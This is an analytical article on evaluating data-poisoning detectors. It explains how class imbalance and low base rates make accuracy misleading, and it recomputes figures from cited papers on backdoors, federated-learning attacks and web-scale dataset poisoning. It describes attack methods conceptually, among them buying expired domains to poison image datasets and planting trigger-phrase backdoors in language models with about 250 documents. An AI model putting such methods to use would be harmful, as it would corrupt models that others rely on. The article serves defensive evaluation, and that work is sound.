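# Accuracy as a measure of poisoning-attack detection, and how class imbalance makes it mislead

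## What a poisoning detector classifies and what accuracy counts

A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data, or the updates that participants send to a shared model, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. A poisoning detector examines the data, the participants or the finished model and labels each item as poisoned or clean. To test a detector, researchers plant poison themselves, run the detector and count how many of its labels are correct. Accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is a common measure. It is easy to misread because poison usually makes up a small part of what the detector examines, so accuracy mostly reflects how well the detector labels clean items.

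In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a neural network to recognise vehicles from recordings made at road junctions. The dataset holds about 9,600 clips in six classes, including about 8,100 clips of cars and 260 of trucks. To poison the training data, Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck clips to "car" and left the audio unchanged. The resulting network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but it still classified 87.6% of all test clips correctly, the same as a network trained on clean labels, so overall accuracy did not reveal the attack. The experiment was small, with only three training runs, and is reported in a single-author preprint. The training data contained only about 182 truck clips, so the attack mislabelled about a quarter of them, which Dahme concedes partly explains its high success rate.

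### The main types of attack

Dahme poisoned the truck clips by label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and leaves the data alone. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work from 2011 in which Biggio and colleagues flipped labels to poison support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. A flipped label adds no strange marks to the data, but a person who plays the clip can hear that the label doesn't match.

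In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and usually relabels them as a class of the attacker's choice. The model learns to predict that class when the trigger appears, but behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

Clean-label poisoning slightly alters an example's features and leaves its label correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, test several such attacks on photographs. One, feature collision, adjusts the poisoned images until the model's internal representation of them is close to that of a single target image. A model trained on them then tends to give the target the poisons' label, and the attacker does not need to alter the target. Inspection by eye is a poor defence, since 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons in an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite.

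These categories overlap. The Narcissus attack, which Han and colleagues also test, is both a backdoor and a clean-label attack because it puts a trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) reproduces the categories of the US standards institute NIST, which lists clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning separately. A classifier's score for naming the attack depends on which list of categories the evaluator chooses.

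### What the detector sorts

An accuracy figure is a share of something, and four different things can fill that place.

The most direct approach is to classify individual training examples. The detector flags images, clips or texts in a dataset as poisoned, and the defender removes them before training.

A detector can also classify clients in federated learning, where many parties train one model together without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results. A malicious client can poison its data or tamper directly with the model it returns. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), each malicious client relabels every example of one class in its data as another class. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*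 (2025), Dou, Wang and colleagues classify all clients again in every round of training and average the results, so each item they count is one client in one round.

Sometimes the defender has only a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests detection on pools of clean and poisoned models, counting each model as one item. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) treat this task as separate from searching for malicious training examples.

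Finally, the item can be an attack that the system has to classify by type. In *Secure Federated Training*, Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2023) compare the weights that clients send back to find malicious clients, and cluster the activity of the models' neurons to identify the type of poisoning.

The unit being classified matters because the share that is poisoned changes with it. Dou and colleagues make 30% of the clients malicious by default, while Han and colleagues plant 500 poisons among 50,000 images, or 1%. A detector that flags nothing would be 70% accurate in the first setting and 99% accurate in the second, so a detection accuracy of 95% is better than flagging nothing only in the first.

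### The confusion matrix and what accuracy weighs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. A detector flags 28 examples, and 8 of those really are poisoned. The table that sets the truth against the detector's verdict is the confusion matrix (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Flagged as poisoned | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
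| Clean | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The base rate, written π, is the share of items that are poisoned, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of poisoned items that it misses, here 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags, here 20 in 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 8 in 28, or 29%.

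FPR and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 20 false alarms, but they divide by different totals. Han and colleagues report a "false-positive rate among removed examples" of 35% to 51% for their own detector on one dataset. That rate is one minus precision. The FPR as defined above, calculated from their removal counts, is under 1.1% for the same detector on the same data.

Accuracy adds up the two kinds of correct verdict and divides by everything: (8 + 970) / 1,000, or 97.8%. To see what drives the figure, write N for the number of items. There are πN poisoned items, and the detector gets a share TPR of them right. There are (1 − π)N clean items, and it gets a share 1 − FPR of them right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

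accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR).

With the numbers above, 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98 again comes to 0.978. Accuracy weights each kind of error by how common its class is, regardless of whether a missed poison does more harm than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that flagged nothing would score 99%. Catching all the poison instead of none adds only one percentage point to accuracy, and a rise of about one point in the FPR cancels that gain.

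The removal counts from Han and colleagues show the effect with real detectors. The table below covers one of their attacks, medium-strength gradient matching, which builds poisons that push training in the direction the attacker wants. SAGE, their own method, starts from 22 already verified images, two of them confirmed poisons, and flags any image that resembles the poisons more than the clean examples. The other three methods are existing defences. The counts are averages over 20 runs, and the rates are calculated from those averages.

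| Detector | Poisons flagged (of 500) | Clean images flagged (of 49,500) | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480.4 | 416.5 | 96.1% | 0.8% | 53.6% | 99.1% |
| Deep k-NN | 39.0 | 186.3 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 17.3% | 98.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 50.6 | 949.4 | 10.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 97.2% |
| EPIC | 59.5 | 20,114.7 | 11.9% | 40.6% | 0.3% | 58.9% |

SAGE finds twelve times as many poisons as Deep k-NN, but its accuracy is less than half a point higher. Only EPIC has clearly lower accuracy, even though it catches more poison than Deep k-NN. Its accuracy is low because it throws away two fifths of the clean data.

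The identity can also be used to check a published table. Dou and colleagues report that an existing detector, FLDetector, had a detection accuracy of 0.70, an FPR of 1.00 and an FNR of 0.00 against a mixed attack on the image dataset STL-10. With 30% of clients malicious, a detector with those error rates would flag every client and have an accuracy of 0.30. The three numbers are consistent only if the FPR and FNR columns were swapped. On that reading, FLDetector flagged no clients, so it missed every malicious one and still had an accuracy of 0.70. Other rows in the table also suggest a swap, though not all of them fit exactly, so it is worth recomputing the figures before relying on either column.

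### Three numbers that share the name accuracy

So far, accuracy has meant detection accuracy, the share of all examined items that the detector classifies correctly. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) uses the word this way, counting both clean and poisoned images, and also reports recall and precision for the poisoned images.

Attack-type accuracy is the share of items for which a classifier names the right kind of attack. If "clean" is one of the possible answers and the test set is mostly clean, the score mostly reflects performance on clean items. A test set of only attacks avoids this problem, but the score then doesn't measure whether the system can tell attacks from clean data. The right attack type can also be unclear. In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a white square on the relabelled truck recordings, which is how a backdoor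 is made. The network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square, so the attack had the effect of plain label flipping.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the victim model, the one under attack, classifies correctly. The 87.6% in the truck study is a clean accuracy. It does not measure any detector's performance, since Dahme ran no detector to get it. Dou and colleagues call the detector's accuracy "detection accuracy" and the victim model's "testing accuracy", but names for metrics are inconsistent across the field, which Abad and colleagues list among its problems.

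A figure called "detection accuracy" may not measure a poisoning detector. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how flipping a few spam labels to legitimate ones degrades the "detection accuracy" of a spam filter. The filter is the victim of the attack, and the figure is its clean accuracy. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, a table row headed "Accuracy" shows 0.96 for models trained on a set of faces, which is how well those models recognise faces. The detector's own score is Youden's J, the TPR minus the FPR, and on those models it ranges from −0.43 to 0.71 depending on the variant of the method. "Recall" can also describe the victim, as in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, which uses "class recall" for the share of one class that the victim model gets right.

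The attack success rate (ASR) also describes the victim model. It is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the trained model gives the output the attacker wants, but papers differ in which inputs they count. Dahme counts unaltered truck clips. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds the trigger to test images from outside the attacker's chosen class and counts how many the model assigns to that class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that only some papers exclude images already in the chosen class. With ten equal classes, including them would give an accurate model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%. For attacks on a single image, Han and colleagues repeat the whole attack 20 times and report the share of trials that succeeded, so their figure moves in steps of five percentage points.

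### Three imbalances

In writing about poisoning, "class imbalance" can mean any of three things. Only the imbalance between poisoned and clean items appears in the accuracy identity, as π.

The mix of attack types also affects the measured TPR. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering, one of the detectors it compares, flags 97.8% of the examples poisoned with BadNets, a simple patch backdoor, but only 9.3% of those poisoned with Narcissus. If an evaluator pooled 90 BadNets examples with 10 Narcissus ones, the TPR would be 89%, which would hide the near-total failure on Narcissus. With equal numbers of each, it would be 54%. Averaging the TPRs for each attack gives the attacks equal weight, but it can still hide a failure on one of them. *SCR* (2026) finds that, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the rival method with the best average TPR detects none of the examples poisoned by the BAAT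 attack.

The victim model's own task also has classes, such as cars and trucks. Cars make up 84.4% of Dahme's clips and trucks 2.7%. If an attack affects only the model's answers for one class, overall accuracy can fall by at most that class's share of the test set, so misclassifying every truck lowers it by at most 2.7 points. Dahme states this bound for any method of attack, which is too strong, because an attack that also disturbs other classes can lower accuracy further. Surprisingly, the measured loss was zero. The clean network may already have misclassified many trucks, or variation between training runs may have hidden a drop.

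Class sizes also limit how much of a dataset can be poisoned. An attacker who keeps labels correct and poisons only images of one chosen class can poison no more images than that class contains. Abad and colleagues hit this limit in their experiments with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, so poisoning a whole class yields a base rate of 1%.

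## Comparing a reported accuracy with a detector that flags nothing

A reader can test any accuracy figure by comparing it with 1 − π, the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing, where π is the fraction of poisoned examples in the test set that produced the figure. Researchers who plant their own poison always know this fraction.

Compared with the baseline, a detector gains one correct label for each poisoned item it flags and loses one for each clean item it flags. It therefore beats the baseline only if it flags more poisoned items than clean ones, which means a precision above 50%. Of the four detectors in Han and colleagues' removal counts, SAGE was the only one with a precision above 50% and the only one that beat the baseline.

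### How much recall an accuracy figure guarantees

The comparison with 1 − π also shows how much poison a detector must have caught to reach its score. Write A for the accuracy. The share of wrong labels, 1 − A, consists of missed poisons and false alarms:

1 − A = π · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The false-alarm term cannot be negative, so π · FNR is at most 1 − A. Dividing by π, and using TPR = 1 − FNR, gives

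TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/π.

In the worst case, every error is a missed poisoned item. An accuracy of 99% on 1,000 items means ten errors. If 50 of the items are poisoned, the detector missed at most ten of them, so its recall is at least 80%. If only ten are poisoned, it could have missed them all, so its recall could be zero.

The guaranteed recall is above zero exactly when A is greater than 1 − π, the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing. The table gives the guaranteed recall for some combinations of accuracy and base rate.

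| Accuracy | π = 33% | π = 20% | π = 5% | π = 1% | π = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84.8% | 75.0% | none | none | none |
| 99% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% | none | none |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 66.7% |

The bound is only a minimum, since some or all of the errors may be false alarms.

If the FPR is also known, the recall can be calculated exactly by subtracting the false alarms from the errors. With 1% poison, an accuracy of 99% and an FPR of 0.5%, the total error is 1%. False alarms account for 0.495 percentage points of that error and missed poisons for the other 0.505, so the detector missed 50.5% of the poison and its recall is 49.5%.

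Rounding makes this calculation less precise when poison is rare. An accuracy rounded to the nearest tenth of a point can be off by up to 0.05 points. Dividing by the base rate π increases that error to as much as five points of recall when π is 1%, and almost 17 points when π is 0.3%.

### The same accuracy at different poison shares

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) tested two detectors on a dataset of German traffic signs. Their attack makes a network classify other signs as an 80 km/h limit whenever a small yellow-green sticker appears. In the standard version, they put the sticker on pictures of 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80. In the clean-label version, they slightly distorted pictures of real 80 km/h signs so that the network would learn less from the sign itself, then added the sticker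 and left the label unchanged.

Both detectors assume that the defender already suspects one class, and they split the images of that class into two clusters. Activation clustering groups the images by the activity they cause in a hidden layer of the network. Heatmap clustering, the method that Schulth and colleagues propose, computes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the network's decision on each image, then groups the images by their heatmaps. The base rate is therefore the poisoned share of the suspected class, which the researchers varied from 33% down to 2%.

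The next table shows activation clustering against the clean-label attack. The baseline and the guaranteed recall are calculated from the published figures.

| Poison in the class | Flag-nothing accuracy | Detector's accuracy | Guaranteed TPR | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 99.09% | 97.2% | 97.24% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.97% | 89.7% | 89.70% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.09% | 81.8% | 84.15% | 0.13% |
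| 2% | 98% | 56.30% | none | 100% | 44.59% |

The detector's accuracy is 99.09% with both 33% and 5% poison, but the share of poison it misses rises from 2.8% to 15.9%. Accuracy stays the same because each percentage point of missed poison lowers accuracy by 0.33 points in the first case and only 0.05 in the second. The detector's lead over one that flags nothing does reflect the change, shrinking from 32 points to four.

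The exact tie is partly luck. When Schulth and colleagues repeated the clean-label attack ten times with 33% poison, varying the sticker's position and the images, activation clustering averaged 90.4%, well below the 99.09% from the single run. They did not repeat the test with 5% poison.

The table above omits their result for 15% poison because its numbers are inconsistent. With no false alarms and a TPR of 89.15%, accuracy should be 98.4%, but the published figure is 96.42%. A poison share of 33% would give exactly that figure and would also fit the heatmap result in the same row. Either the label or the numbers in that row are probably wrong.

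At 2% poison, low accuracy does show that something is wrong. Against the standard attack, activation clustering was 52.91% accurate and heatmap clustering 52.85%, while flagging nothing would have scored 98%. Neither detector caught any poisoned images, although the attack succeeded every time. But their accuracy was low because each flagged about 46% of the clean images. Against the clean-label attack, also at 2% poison, activation clustering caught every poisoned image, but its accuracy was only 56.30%. At this base rate, going from no recall to perfect recall can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points.

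A likely explanation is that the clustering algorithm always makes two groups. When the poisoned images are too few to form their own group, the algorithm splits the clean images roughly in half, and the poisoned images can end up in either half.

Schulth and colleagues also clustered the raw pixels as a simple baseline. With 33% poison, two versions of this method had accuracies of 65.5% and 63.1%, which they describe as about two thirds. A detector that flags nothing would have scored 67%. Although the two versions had similar accuracies, one caught 51.5% of the poison and the other 32.0%.

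### Scores below the baseline

Accuracies below the baseline also occur in federated learning, where the detector classifies clients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FLForensics, a method for finding the malicious clients after an attack has succeeded. It starts when someone notices an input that the finished model misclassifies in the way the attacker wanted.

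During training, the server saves the model and the clients' updates from some rounds. Afterwards it estimates how far each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen class also push the model that way, so the server computes a second score for each client on an unrelated input. Both scores are high for these honest clients, but only the first is high for malicious clients. The server then clusters the clients by their two scores and flags the clusters that look malicious.

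In the tests of FLForensics, 20% of the clients are malicious by default, which means 20 out of 100 in most tests and 8 out of 40 in tests on fruit photographs. A detector that flags no one would have an accuracy of 0.80. FLForensics had an accuracy of at least 0.95 in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack, which guarantees a recall of at least 75% when 20% of clients are malicious. In the test where its accuracy was 0.95, it caught seven of the eight malicious clients.

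The methods that Jia and colleagues compare with their own did worse, and ten of those methods' 45 accuracies are below 0.80. Poison Forensics is an earlier method for data held in one place, which they adapted to clients. FLForensics-G combines another existing way of scoring training examples with their clustering idea. FLForensics-A is a reduced version of their method that uses only the first score. The client counts below are calculated from the published rates.

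| Method | Dataset and attack | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLForensics-G | Fruit photographs, edge attack | 0 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 0.70 |
| FLForensics-A | Fruit photographs, edge attack | 4 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 0.80 |
| FLForensics-G | Fashion-MNIST, scaling attack | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.74 |
| Poison Forensics | MNIST, ALIE attack | 20 of 20 | 26 of 80 | 0.74 |

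In the edge attack on fruit photographs, malicious clients add pictures of unripe bananas labeled as cucumbers. FLForensics-G flagged four honest clients and no malicious ones. Its accuracy was still 0.70, which could be mistaken for the score of a detector that catches some attackers. FLForensics-A flagged four malicious and four honest clients. The correct flags offset the false ones, so its accuracy was 0.80, the same as that of a detector that flags nothing.

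Two methods can have the same accuracy and fail in opposite ways. Poison Forensics and FLForensics-G both scored 0.74 in tests with 20 malicious clients each. Poison Forensics found all 20 but also flagged 26 honest clients, while FLForensics-G missed 18 of the 20. The tests used different datasets and attacks, so they don't show which method is better.

A score below the baseline does not prove that a detector is useless. Jia and colleagues also tested the methods on a centrally stored training set in which 10% of the images carried a trigger. Poison Forensics caught all of the poisoned images and flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 0.831, against 0.90 for flagging nothing, but a defender with plenty of data might accept losing those clean images. The baseline comparison shows only that the accuracy figure is not evidence of detection. Scoring a detector when one kind of error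 matters more than the other is a separate problem.

An accuracy far below the baseline can come from a perfect separation of the two groups. FLDetector, the existing detector that Dou and colleagues also tested, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. In three of the 15 tests that Jia and colleagues ran on it, all against an attack called "a little is enough" (ALIE), its accuracy was 0.000 because it flagged every honest client and passed every malicious one. Reversing its labels would have given perfect accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know which clients are malicious can't tell that the labels need reversing.

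### When the more sensitive detector has the lower accuracy

Accuracy can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detectors A and B examine the same items. Writing out the accuracy of each and subtracting gives

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = π · (TPR of A − TPR of B) − (1 − π) · (FPR of A − FPR of B).

If detector A catches more poison than detector B but also raises more false alarms, A has the higher accuracy only if π times its gain in TPR exceeds (1 − π) times its increase in FPR. The comparison with flagging nothing is the special case in which B's TPR and FPR are both zero.

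Under this rule, A must gain more than (1 − π)/π points of TPR for each extra point of FPR. That is about two points when a third of the items are poisoned, four at a base rate of 20%, 19 at 5%, 99 at 1% and 332 at 0.3%. Since TPR cannot rise by more than 100 points, no detector can make up for an extra third of a point of FPR at a base rate of 0.3%.

Ranking detectors by accuracy can mislead even when poison is common. In a further test with 33% poison, Schulth and colleagues made the sticker on the traffic signs fainter. With the faintest sticker, heatmap clustering was more accurate than activation clustering (81.6% against 79.0%) but caught less of the poison (58.5% against 74.3%). Activation clustering's higher recall added 5.2 points to its accuracy, but its extra false alarms subtracted 7.8. With a somewhat stronger sticker, activation clustering had higher accuracy and recall. The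 claim by Schulth and colleagues that heatmap clustering consistently performs better does not hold for faint stickers.

Setting the difference between the two accuracies to zero gives the base rate at which the ranking turns:

π = extra FPR / (gain in TPR + extra FPR).

The detector with fewer false alarms has the higher accuracy below this value, and the more sensitive one does above it. For the faintest sticker, this value is 42%.

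### Detectors on data with unequal classes

The effect is much larger when poison is rare, as it was in the experiments of *RPP*. *RPP* tested how detectors perform when the victim model's own classes are unequal in size. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a ratio of 100 leaves one class with 5,000 images and the other nine with 50 each. The attacker puts a trigger on images from the small classes and relabels them as the large one. Because the network is already biased towards the large class, the same number of poisoned images gives the attack a higher success rate as the imbalance ratio rises.

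Many detectors get worse under the same conditions. The explanation in *RPP* is that they rely on patterns across the whole dataset, such as clusters, class averages or a single threshold for all examples. The large class dominates these patterns, and the small classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. The appendix goes through the detectors one by one:

- Activation clustering needs the poisoned examples to form a group of their own, and they are too few compared with the clean ones.
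- ABL picks out examples with unusual training losses, but it often isolates only two or three poisoned ones.
- ASSET looks for suspicious examples within each small batch of training data, and many batches contain no poison at all.
- SCALE-UP flags images whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are scaled up. A network biased towards the large class gives steady predictions for clean images too, so false alarms multiply.

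These explanations fit the measured error rates, but they come from reasoning about how each method works, and no separate experiment isolated each cause. Activation clustering, ABL and ASSET tend to flag too few samples, while SCALE-UP flags too many. When poison is rare, flagging too few samples barely lowers a detector's accuracy.

The RPP detector scores each example separately. The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, so that the network learns any backdoor. The detector then adds random noise to an image and records the largest change in any class's predicted probability. It repeats this three times and averages the results. A trigger is a strong signal that survives noise, so the predictions for a poisoned image should change less than those for a clean one.

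To set the threshold, the detector computes the same score for 100 images known to be clean and picks a value that only about 5% of them score below. It flags any image in the suspect data that scores at or below this value. The threshold varies with the network. It is about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, where noise barely changes the biased network's predictions. The method needs a few trusted images, and it works only if the preliminary network has learned the backdoor.

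The table shows six of the detectors at an imbalance ratio of 100, tested on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, the simple patch backdoor. TED, the only one not yet described, tracks how an image's representation changes from layer to layer. The TPRs and FPRs are published results, and the accuracies are calculated from them for two assumed base rates.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Accuracy if 1% is poisoned | Accuracy if 20% is poisoned |
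|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Activation clustering | 39.2% | 0.4% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| ABL | 0.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 79.8% |
| RPP | 100.0% | 9.2% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TED | 76.9% | 9.3% | 90.6% | 87.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 90.7% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 61.9% |

ASSET, a published detector, performs the same as the baseline that flags nothing, and with 1% poison it ties for the highest accuracy. ABL also catches no poison, yet its accuracy is eight points higher than that of RPP, which catches all of it. RPP's TPR is 100 points higher than ABL's and its FPR is nine points higher, a gain of about 11 points of TPR for each added point of FPR. At 1% poison, it would have to gain 99 points of TPR for each added point of FPR to match ABL's accuracy. RPP is more accurate than ABL only above 8.3% poison, and more accurate than activation clustering, which misses three fifths of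 the poison, only above 12.6%.

*RPP* gives no poison rate for this comparison. When it gives one for other experiments on similarly imbalanced data, the rate is usually 0.3%, which in one MNIST test meant 18 poisoned images. At 0.3%, ABL would be 99.5% accurate, RPP 90.8% and flagging nothing 99.7%. RPP scores lower because it would flag about 31 clean images for every poisoned one. But a defender who compared only their accuracies would choose ABL over RPP, even though ABL leaves all the poison in place.

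On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rises while a detector fails. The published error rates are again for BadNets, and the accuracies are calculated with an assumed base rate of 0.3%.

| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering: TPR | FPR | Accuracy | SCALE-UP: TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 89.5% | 98.9% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 91.0% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
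| 100 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 84.3% | 16.0% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Activation clustering becomes more accurate at every step as its recall falls from 62% to almost nothing. SCALE-UP first loses accuracy because it flags more and more clean images, though it still catches all the poisoned ones. Between ratios of 100 and 200 it stops flagging almost anything, and its accuracy jumps from 16.0% to 99.5%. Someone who saw only the accuracies would conclude that severe imbalance had made SCALE-UP a better detector.

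RPP also weakens as the imbalance grows. At a ratio of 200 on CIFAR-10, it caught 83.3% of the BadNets examples and 56.7% of those made with Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor. It still caught far more than most of its rivals, and the abstract of *RPP* calls this "significantly higher detection accuracy". The advantage mostly holds for TPR and FPR, which the experiments measure. If accuracy means the share of examples classified correctly, the claim would be false at a base rate of 0.3%, where RPP would score about nine points lower than a detector that flags nothing.

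## Finding the base rate and adjusting a laboratory score to it

Researchers often put far more poison in a test set than a real dataset or network of clients is likely to contain. The accuracy and precision they measure apply only to a population with the same share of poison. The TPR and FPR can apply to other populations because each is measured on one class alone. An evaluator who knows both can recompute accuracy and precision for any base rate, as long as the TPR and FPR don't change with it.

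### How much poison experiments contain

Most of the tests described so far had 2% to 33% poison in one class of images, 20% or 30% malicious clients, or 1% poison in a whole training set. A pool with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models has a base rate of 50%.

High poisoning rates make the TPR easier to measure. Each miss lowers the TPR by ten percentage points if there are ten poisoned items, but by only 0.2 if there are 500. At a base rate of 0.01%, an experiment would need five million items to include 500 poisoned ones. A simulation with 100 clients cannot have a rate below 1% unless it has no attackers at all.

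Jia and colleagues give another reason for testing FLForensics with at least 10% of clients malicious. They say attacks by fewer clients are not effective. But the work they cite is about untargeted attacks, which try to make a model worse on all inputs, while FLForensics deals with targeted attacks. An attacker who wants one particular mistake may need less poison.

### How much poison an attacker can place

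In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out what share of a large image dataset an outsider could control. The maintainers of these datasets often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domains expire before then, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images at the old addresses, but can't change the captions.

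By spending $60 on expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, or of the larger COYO-700M. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. Older datasets contain more expired domains, so the same amount would have been enough to control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 face photographs from 2014.

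An attack can work with much less poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images to text. The model gave the targeted image the label they wanted in 60% of cases. With the same number of poisoned images, they made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

For language models, the share of poison may be the wrong quantity to fix in advance. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They added documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents,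 but not with 100. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, rather than on their share. They found the same when they fine-tuned a model that had finished its main training. If this continues to hold for larger models, the lowest base rate at which an attack works will keep falling as datasets grow. The figure of 250 documents indicates how little poison a detector may have to find, but an attacker could add more.

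In federated learning, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that an attacker can realistically poison the data of up to about 0.1% of clients in a large network of phones or similar devices. To manipulate the model updates directly, the attacker must break into the devices, which lowers the limit to about 0.01%. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%.

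The argument is mainly about cost. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25. Buying phones for even 0.01% of the installations would cost $2.5 million, before the attacker pays anyone to break into them and keep the malicious code working. Attackers could rent or build a network of hacked phones instead, but they could probably make more money by using it for fraud or ransomware.

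These limits are judgements drawn from surveys and discussions with experts, and they assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Jia et al. and Dou et al. both let the attacker inject fake clients, and if these are cheap to create, the price of phones hardly matters. The limits also don't apply to small networks of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together and one is malicious, the base rate is 10%. Shejwalkar et al. consider attacks in such networks unlikely to matter, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software.

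In their experiments, when the server simply averaged the clients' updates, manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on one handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust at these rates, which seems generous given a ten-point loss. When the server combined updates in a more robust way, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. So, at least for untargeted attacks, whether a few clients can do harm depends on the server's defences. The tests of FLForensics use plain averaging by default.

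| Items examined | Poisoned share | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Images in one traffic-sign class | 2% to 33% | Experiments by Schulth and colleagues |
| Clients | 30% | Default of Dou and colleagues |
| Clients | 20% | Default of Jia and colleagues |
| Small photographs | 1% | Experiments by Han and colleagues |
| Clients with poisoned data | Up to 0.1% | Practical limit argued by Shejwalkar and colleagues |
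| Clients sending manipulated updates | Up to 0.01% | Practical limit argued by Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Web images | 0.01% | Affordable for $60, from Carlini and colleagues |
| Web images | 0.00025% | Enough for a successful test attack by Carlini and colleagues |
| Training text of language models | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 250 documents, from Souly and colleagues |

The low figures in the table describe what a dataset might contain if someone attacked it, and none is an observed frequency of attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner and whose images had also changed. In one dataset they found a single match, which belonged to a domain dealer who served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they inspected a few thousand domains. For most datasets the true base rate may well be zero.

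The base rate also depends on when the defender runs the detector. FLForensics starts only after someone has noticed a suspicious misclassification, so its base rate is the share of malicious clients in networks where an attack has apparently succeeded, which should be higher than the average over all networks. By contrast, a detector that runs in every training round may rarely encounter a malicious client. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random for each round, about 95% of rounds will contain none.

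### From error rates to precision

Precision changes much more than accuracy when poison becomes rare. Among N items, πN are poisoned, and the detector correctly flags πN · TPR of them. It also flags (1 − π)N · FPR clean items. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% labels 99% of the poisoned items and 99% of the clean items correctly, so its accuracy is 99% at every base rate.

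| Base rate | Correct flags per million items | False flags per million items | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99% |

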